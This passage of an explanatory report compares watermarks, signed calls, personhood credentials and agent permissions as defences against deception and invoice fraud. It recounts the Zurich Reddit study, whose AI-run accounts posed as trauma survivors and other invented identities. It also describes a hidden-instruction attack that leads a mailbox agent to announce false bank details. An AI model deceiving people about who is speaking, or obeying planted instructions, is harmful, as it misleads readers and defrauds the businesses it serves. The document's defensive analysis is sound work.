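Unlike the experiments so far, a University of Zurich study relied heavily on false stories about the speaker's life. The researchers ran it on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, AI-run accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months. The researchers measured success by counting "deltas", which users award to comments that change their minds.

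The accounts posted invented personal histories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one account that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another that wrote "as a Black man" and a third that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. Some comments also used a second model's guesses about the reader's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics.

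The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, in a post reproduced in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025). The researchers told them that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject's importance justified breaking the forum's rules. The moderators replied that they would have refused permission. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers decided not to publish their results.

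None of the comments disclosed the use of AI, so the study had no labeled group for comparison. It is more useful as an example of deception about who is speaking. In *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), a moderator told Retraction Watch that the accounts had broken Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation.

A reader commenting on that article objected that the comments' effect came from their words, not their source, and that everyone on the forum uses a pseudonym anyway. The labeling experiments largely support this objection for ordinary arguments. The objection is less convincing for a comment that begins "I work at a domestic violence shelter", because that claim gives the reader a reason to trust what follows, and the reason no longer holds if nobody behind the account works at a shelter.

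An AI label would have made readers doubt these stories, but it would not have been a reliable test of them, because honest people use language models too. Proof that a person controlled each account would not have been enough either, because the Zurich researchers were people and said they had reviewed every comment before posting it.

### Three harms and what provenance can do

The word "manipulation" covers at least three harms, which call for different evidence.

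| Harm | Example | What tool provenance adds | What sender provenance adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| False identity | A stranger claims to be a trauma counselor | A reason for doubt, but no proof | Proof, if someone can verify the claimed identity |
| Many accounts posing as independent people | One operator writes as 1,000 residents | Evidence of a shared tool across many posts | Strong protection, if each person can get only one credential |
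| Misleading argument from a known speaker | A campaign's chatbot gives false figures | Very little | Someone to hold responsible |

Sender provenance is harder to use to verify personal experience than to verify a company's name. A forum could ask counselors to prove their qualifications, but a survivor of sexual violence may be willing to speak only under a pseudonym and probably has no credential to show.

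One person using many false accounts can badly distort a decision. Suppose a council is considering a housing development, and each resident's independent report of flooding at the site doubles the odds that the problem is real. Ten such reports multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If one person wrote all ten, they should multiply the odds by no more than 2. To correct this error, the council needs to know how many different people wrote the reports, but not their names.

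Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a copy of 404 Media's report, says Reddit's spam filters eventually hid 21 of the 34 accounts the Zurich researchers created. The other 13 were still active when the moderators published their list. A limit of one account per person would have made the experiment much harder to run, although an operator could still pay real people to post.

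Provenance helps least when a known speaker makes a misleading argument, such as when an authenticated chatbot invents a statistic. This harm could be large. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that frontier models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 people.

Readers have trouble catching such inventions. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The researchers detected the inaccurate claims through content inspection, extracting claims from each message and checking them against web sources.

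Knowing the sender still helps after someone finds a false claim. If a campaign has signed its chatbot's messages, it can't easily deny having sent them, and voters or regulators know whom to hold responsible.

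## Credentials for callers, account holders and AI agents

Signatures can identify senders outside email too. US phone companies sign the numbers that calls come from, some organizations issue credentials showing that an account holder is a real person, and developers are working on credentials for AI agents. The clerk can use any of these to narrow down who could have made a payment request, but not to learn everything that matters about it.

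### Signed telephone calls

The fraudster who emailed new bank details might also phone the clerk and offer to confirm the change, with Harlow Print's number showing on the clerk's screen. Caller ID has the same weakness as the From line in an email, because the calling side supplies it and can falsify it.

US phone companies counter this with a set of standards called STIR/SHAKEN. *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of rules proposed by the US communications regulator, the FCC, explains how the standards work.

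1. The caller's phone company creates a short record containing its own name, the calling number and a grade of A, B or C, known as the attestation level.
2. It signs the record and sends it along with the call.
3. The recipient's phone company uses a public key to check the signature. It can then take the result into account when it decides whether to block or label the call.

The grade reflects what the signing company knows about its customer.

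| Grade | Does the company know the customer? | Has it confirmed the customer's right to use the number? |
|---|---|---|
| A (full) | Yes | Yes |
| B (partial) | Yes | No |
| C (gateway) | No, it only brought the call onto the network | No |

Harlow Print's own phone company can give its calls an A. If the fraudster calls through another company and displays Harlow Print's number, that company, if honest, should give the call no more than a B. But a B doesn't prove fraud, because a business may legitimately display its main number when it calls from another line.

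An A doesn't prove that the caller is honest either. A robocaller can rent its own numbers and qualify for one, much as a fraudster can pass DMARC with a domain they own. The grade also doesn't show who is holding the phone or whether the voice is cloned.

### How many signed calls are unwanted

TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* reports that 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature, the highest share the company had recorded. Its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* reported 38.0%, an 18-month low. TransNexus sells software for blocking robocalls, and its figures come from hundreds of phone companies that use its products.

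The last column of the next table can be calculated from the other two.

| Grade, August 2026 | Share of all calls | Share of these that were robocalls | Robocalls per 10,000 calls of all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% | 54 |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% | 22 |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% | 62 |

The three grades add up to 47.5% of calls, not 54.8%, and TransNexus does not explain the difference. Among the graded calls, about 39% of the robocalls had an A, mostly because so many calls have an A. The rate of robocalls among A-graded calls is low.

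The overall robocall rate was 3.2%, so an A roughly halves the odds that a call is a robocall and a C multiplies them by about 2.5. This is useful evidence for a filter but too weak to use alone, because a company that blocked every call with a C would block about 12 other calls for each robocall. The figures also exclude fraudsters who dial by hand, as the one who phones the clerk probably would.

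A missing signature is weak evidence too. Because 45% of calls arrive unsigned, a missing signature would only about double the odds of fraud, even if every fraudulent call lacked one. Many honest calls lose their signatures when they pass through older circuits, because STIR/SHAKEN works only on internet-based phone networks. TNS (2025), which sells call analysis to phone companies, found that 86% of traffic between the largest US carriers was signed in 2024. Between other carriers, the percentage of signed calls fell by nearly 25% that year.

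Some of these losses may be deliberate. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025*, TransNexus suspects that certain companies send calls over older circuits to remove their own names from calls they have signed.

### Phone companies that grade their own customers

A domain signs its own mail under DKIM, whereas under STIR/SHAKEN a phone company grades the calls of its paying customers. A company that profits from robocalls therefore has a reason to grade generously. TransNexus found that the ten signing companies with the highest share of robocalls gave an A to 89.4% of the calls they signed in September 2025 and 71% in August 2026.

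Even an honest company can give an A to the wrong caller. TNS reports declining trust in the grade and cites fraud with SIM boxes, devices that hold many SIM cards and place calls from genuine mobile numbers.

In May 2026, the FCC proposed stricter conditions for each grade, fewer exemptions from signing and more ways to cut off companies that let illegal calls through. An October 2025 proposal comes closer to what the clerk needs. If a phone company chose to show an A on the recipient's phone, it would also have to send verified information about who the caller is.

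A signature on an unwanted call is still useful because it identifies the company that let the call onto the network, which investigators can use to trace the call. TransNexus recommends that receiving companies track each signer's reputation. The clerk would still do better to hang up and dial Harlow Print's number from the company's records than to rely on any grade.

### Proving that an account belongs to one real person

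One person can own a thousand authentic phone numbers or email addresses, so a council can't tell from signatures on calls and emails whether 1,000 comments about a housing development came from 1,000 residents.

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that lets its holder prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing their name or anything else about themselves. The researchers, who include staff of OpenAI and Microsoft, require that an issuer give each person at most one credential. They also require that nobody can use the credential to link a person's activity on different websites, even if the issuer and the websites pool their records.

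The researchers leave the technical design open. One common design would work like this for the council's website:

1. A resident proves to an issuer, such as a government office, that they are a real person who has not enrolled before. They might show a passport or appear in person.
2. The issuer certifies a secret number, s, that stays on the resident's phone.
3. When the resident signs up on the council's website, v, the phone calculates a pseudonym, P = F(s, v), where F is a function that nobody can feasibly run backward to find s.
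4. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the website that an issuer certified the secret behind P without revealing the secret.

If the resident tries to open a second account, the phone produces the same pseudonym, so the website can refuse. On another website, v is different, so the resident has an unrelated pseudonym.

Adler and colleagues prefer several competing issuers because a single one would have too much power. Having several somewhat weakens the limit on accounts per person. If a website accepts m issuers and allows k accounts per credential, one person can open up to mk accounts. With three issuers and one account per credential, someone who wants to pose as 1,000 residents needs the credentials of at least 334 people.

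The limit works even when a watermark has nothing to detect. Adler and colleagues describe a network of AI-run accounts that deceive readers about how popular a view is by reposting only what real people have written.

A website can also ban a person instead of an account. If each credential allowed only one account, the Zurich researchers would have had to find a new person each time Reddit's filters hid one of their accounts.

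The credential would not help the clerk, however, because a fraudster is also a real person and can enroll honestly. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that the credential does not verify anyone's legal identity. It also does not prove that a person writes the posts, since the holder can verify an account and then let an AI run it.

### What existing systems show

The largest system of this kind is World, whose users verify themselves with an eye-scanning device called the Orb. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company that led World's early development. World had about 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, and Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported about 17.9 million verified people in April 2026. The Canadian province of British Columbia issues a similar credential.

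Among World's partners, Tinder uses the system to show a "verified human" badge, Zoom plans to use it against deepfakes in video calls, and DocuSign is testing it for digital signatures. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that World has also launched tools for banks.

These partnerships show that businesses want such a credential, but not how much deception it prevents. The label's meaning can also vary, because each company decides what level of verification to require. Adler and colleagues did not assess whether World meets their two requirements.

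Eighteen million people are about 0.2% of the world's population. If only 0.2% of a website's honest users have the credential, its absence is almost no evidence of deception. A website can still reward those who have it. World says for a limited time, Tinder users who verify with an Orb receive five free Boosts, each of which makes a profile one of the most prominent in its area. The offer may speed up adoption, but it also makes other users' profiles a little harder to find.

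### Exclusion, sale and the power of issuers

Adler and colleagues expect an AI agent's lack of a credential to become more informative over time. They argue that if people with nothing to hide can easily prove that they stand behind their agents, most will do so, and others will become more suspicious of agents without that proof.

The argument depends on honest people being able and willing to get a credential. Adler and colleagues cite a count of about 850 million people who have no official identity document, and others may distrust the issuer or refuse an eye scan. Suppose that 1% of a website's accounts are deceptive, and that 80% of the honest accounts and 40% of the deceptive ones have a credential. An account without a credential is then about three times as likely to be deceptive as the average account, but 97% of such accounts are honest, so blocking them would mostly silence honest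 people.

Adler and colleagues recognize that readers might dismiss what unverified people write, and that a hostile government could suppress dissent by denying credentials to its critics. They suggest that exclusion is less likely if websites require the credential only for extra features. But Fortune (2026) warns that opting out may become difficult in some parts of the digital economy.

A second objection is that people can sell, lend or lose their credentials. Adler and colleagues discuss "authentication farms", where people would verify accounts and hand them over to bots. Workers already solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep bots out, for a fraction of a cent each.

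A limit on accounts would make this trade more expensive. If renting a credential cost $20 and a website allowed one account per credential, 1,000 accounts would cost $20,000, and the operator would have to pay again after every ban. That would ruin most spammers but hardly matter to someone planning a single large fraud, since the average loss in business email compromise is $123,000.

Issuers can require people to prove periodically that they still hold their own credentials. Issuers also have to decide how easily people can replace a lost or stolen credential. Easy replacement helps victims of theft, but it may also help someone obtain a second credential.

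The third objection concerns the issuers. The cryptography can stop an issuer from tracking what people do online, but it cannot stop the issuer from refusing to enroll them or inventing people. An issuer that invented 10,000 people could supply the kind of false crowd the system is supposed to prevent. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits and a choice of issuers. They also warn that cryptocurrencies tied to some existing systems, including World's, may complicate the relationship between issuers and users.

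These objections are stronger for some uses than for others. A council that counts each verified person once, but still reads unverified comments, gets much of the protection without excluding anyone. Requiring people to verify before they can post at all is much harder to justify.

### People who sign their own content

A personhood credential hides its holder's name, but sometimes the recipient needs the name. RealStamp's *Article 50 Needs a Verifiable “Who”* (2026) proposes that people sign what they publish. RealStamp makes software for this purpose. It posted the idea on Futurium, a discussion platform run by the European Commission, but the idea is not a Commission proposal.

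Under RealStamp, the author's phone or computer would hold a private key in a protected chip and use it to sign each text or image. A public log would record the signature. RealStamp would work with C2PA, the standard behind the Content Credentials that Anthropic attaches to images. The author could use AI freely, because the signature is meant to show readers that a person takes responsibility for the content, whichever tool produced it.

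A signature by the individual sender could help the clerk more than a domain signature does. If the finance director had to sign every payment request on a personal device, a fraudster who broke into the director's mailbox could not produce a valid request without that device. But the clerk would need a reliable copy of the director's public key. Such keys are hard to distribute, which is one reason DMARC's designers left out signatures by individual senders.

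A cryptographer who replied to RealStamp's post in June 2026 pointed out that a signature does not rule out a bot, since software might control the device. The cryptographer suggested requiring a fingerprint or another physical gesture for each signature, and asked how RealStamp would cancel a compromised device's key without casting doubt on everything its owner had signed before. A trusted timestamp could help by showing which signatures came before the compromise.

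Signing also reveals more about authors than a personhood credential does. If the same public key appears on everything a person publishes, readers can link all of it, and one mistake may reveal a pseudonymous author's name. The cryptographer suggested a zero-knowledge proof that some accountable person signed the content, which would protect the author but make it harder for readers to hold anyone responsible.

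### Agents that use a person's account

AI agents make it less clear what an authentic account shows. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, which its *Introducing dots* calls "always-on agents". *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) relays OpenAI's description of an early tester who had forgotten to invoice a publication. His dot noticed, prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved.

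Suppose the bookkeeper at Harlow Print connects the billing mailbox to a dot. An invoice from that mailbox could then reach the clerk in several ways.

| How the invoice came about | Did the bookkeeper approve it? | DMARC |
|---|---|---|
| The bookkeeper wrote it | Yes | Passes |
| The dot wrote it and the bookkeeper checked it | Yes | Passes |
| The dot sent it under a general permission | Only in advance | Passes |
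| Someone tricked the dot into sending it | No | Passes |
| A fraudster took over the mailbox | No | Passes |

DMARC gives the same result each time. It shows that someone or something with access to the account sent the invoice, but not that a person wrote or saw it. A watermark might reveal that a model wrote the text, but the bookkeeper could still have read and approved it.

As the fourth row of the table shows, an attacker can misuse an account without stealing it by hiding instructions in web pages or messages from strangers that an agent reads. A fraudster might email Harlow Print with a hidden instruction for the dot to notify all customers of a new bank account. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its protections against hidden instructions on web pages reduce this risk but do not remove it.

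OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) says that users define what their dots may do on their own and that a separate check runs before a dot acts. These controls protect the bookkeeper, but the clerk can't see which permissions the bookkeeper gave or whether the check worked.

*Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that dots can now sign in to websites with passwords from a password manager. The user approves the login, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. A website that checks only the login can therefore confirm that the user allowed access, but not who is choosing each action.

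Treating all agents as suspicious would repeat the mistake of treating all machine-written text as suspicious. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced on December 2, 2026 that dots were available worldwide to subscribers of the company's cheaper Plus plan. As honest suppliers increasingly use agents for routine invoices, an agent's involvement will become even weaker evidence of fraud.

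### Showing whom an agent represents

Adler and colleagues describe a form of deception in which an AI openly presents itself as an agent but claims to represent a person who does not exist. They propose linking agents to personhood credentials. An online marketplace could then check that an agent represents a real person, and suspend that person if they fail to deal with harm the agent causes.

The marketplace could also detect when several agents have the same owner. Otherwise, a buyer might send ten agents to make low offers for a used bicycle, to make the seller think it is worth less. If all ten had to present the same pseudonym, the seller could count them as one buyer.

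A personhood credential alone does not reveal who owns an agent. Adler and colleagues note that someone would need to know this to sue over harm the agent caused. They expect agents to need a fuller system of certificates that confirm an agent's identity and which data and applications it may use. They compare these to the certificates that let a browser check that it has reached the right website.

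Axios reports that Okta, which manages logins for businesses, and Vercel, which hosts websites, are working with World on tools that check only whether a human approved an agent's action. Such a tool could stop an agent from acting entirely on its own, but the clerk needs to know more than that a human approved, because the human could be a fraudster approving a false invoice.

The clerk needs to know that Harlow Print authorized this agent to make this request. Harlow Print could sign a statement that the agent may send invoices of up to $20,000 to existing customers until December 31 but may not change bank details. The clerk's payment software would accept a request from the agent only if

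Harlow Print's signature is valid, the agent proves it is the one named, the request is within the permission, and the permission is still in force.

If hidden instructions then tricked the agent into announcing a new bank account, the software would refuse the change without having to judge whether the email sounded honest or work out who wrote it. It would not catch a false invoice for $19,000 payable to the usual account, but that money would at least go to Harlow Print, which could return it.

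A fraudster who has taken over the bookkeeper's mailbox can get around this check by leaving out the agent's credential and writing as the bookkeeper. The clerk's employer would therefore have to apply the stricter rule to every change of bank details, whether or not the sender claims to be an agent. It could require a signature from the bookkeeper's own device, or a phone call to a number already on file.

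Requiring a person to approve every action also has limits. If a dot asks the bookkeeper to approve 200 emails a day and each takes 30 seconds to read, reading them takes an hour and 40 minutes. The bookkeeper may start approving them unread, and the signature would then show only that someone pressed a button. Personal approval makes more sense for the few requests that could cause a large loss.

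### Dependence on sound cryptography

All these credentials depend on signatures or proofs that an attacker can't forge. Adler and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that AI can neither pass as a person offline nor break the best cryptography. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

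The companies did not name any algorithms, so outsiders can't tell from the statement whether it concerns the signatures used for email, phone calls or personhood credentials. They said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Sender credentials can move to those standards, but their users would have to replace keys and update a lot of software.

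### Watermarks and sender credentials compared

A message can carry several of these kinds of evidence at once. An invoice might have a watermark from the model that wrote it, a signature from Harlow Print's domain and another from the bookkeeper's device.

| | Watermark | Domain or call signature | Personhood credential | Signature by a named person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it shows | A particular company's model probably helped write the text | Which domain sent the email, or which phone company signed the call | A real person holds the account and can open only a few | A particular person's device approved the content |
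| Who must cooperate | AI companies and whoever runs the detector | Domain owners or phone companies, on both ends | Issuers, users and websites | Authors, device makers and recipients |
| What its absence means | Almost nothing | Strong evidence of forgery if the domain's honest mail nearly always passes DMARC, but little for a phone call | Little while few honest people have one | Little, unless the recipient expects that person to sign |
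| How it fails | Short or rewritten text, models without a watermark | Lookalike domains, hijacked accounts, undeserved A grades | Sale, theft, dishonest issuers | Stolen devices, approval without reading |
| Cost to privacy and anonymous speech | Low if it contains no user data, which outsiders can't verify | Reveals a domain or phone number, which may identify a person | Low if optional and well designed, high if people need one to speak | High, because it ties everything a person signs together |
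| Who can answer for the message | The AI company's customer, if the company's records identify one | The domain's owner or the phone company | The account holder, who can lose the account but stays anonymous | The person who signed |
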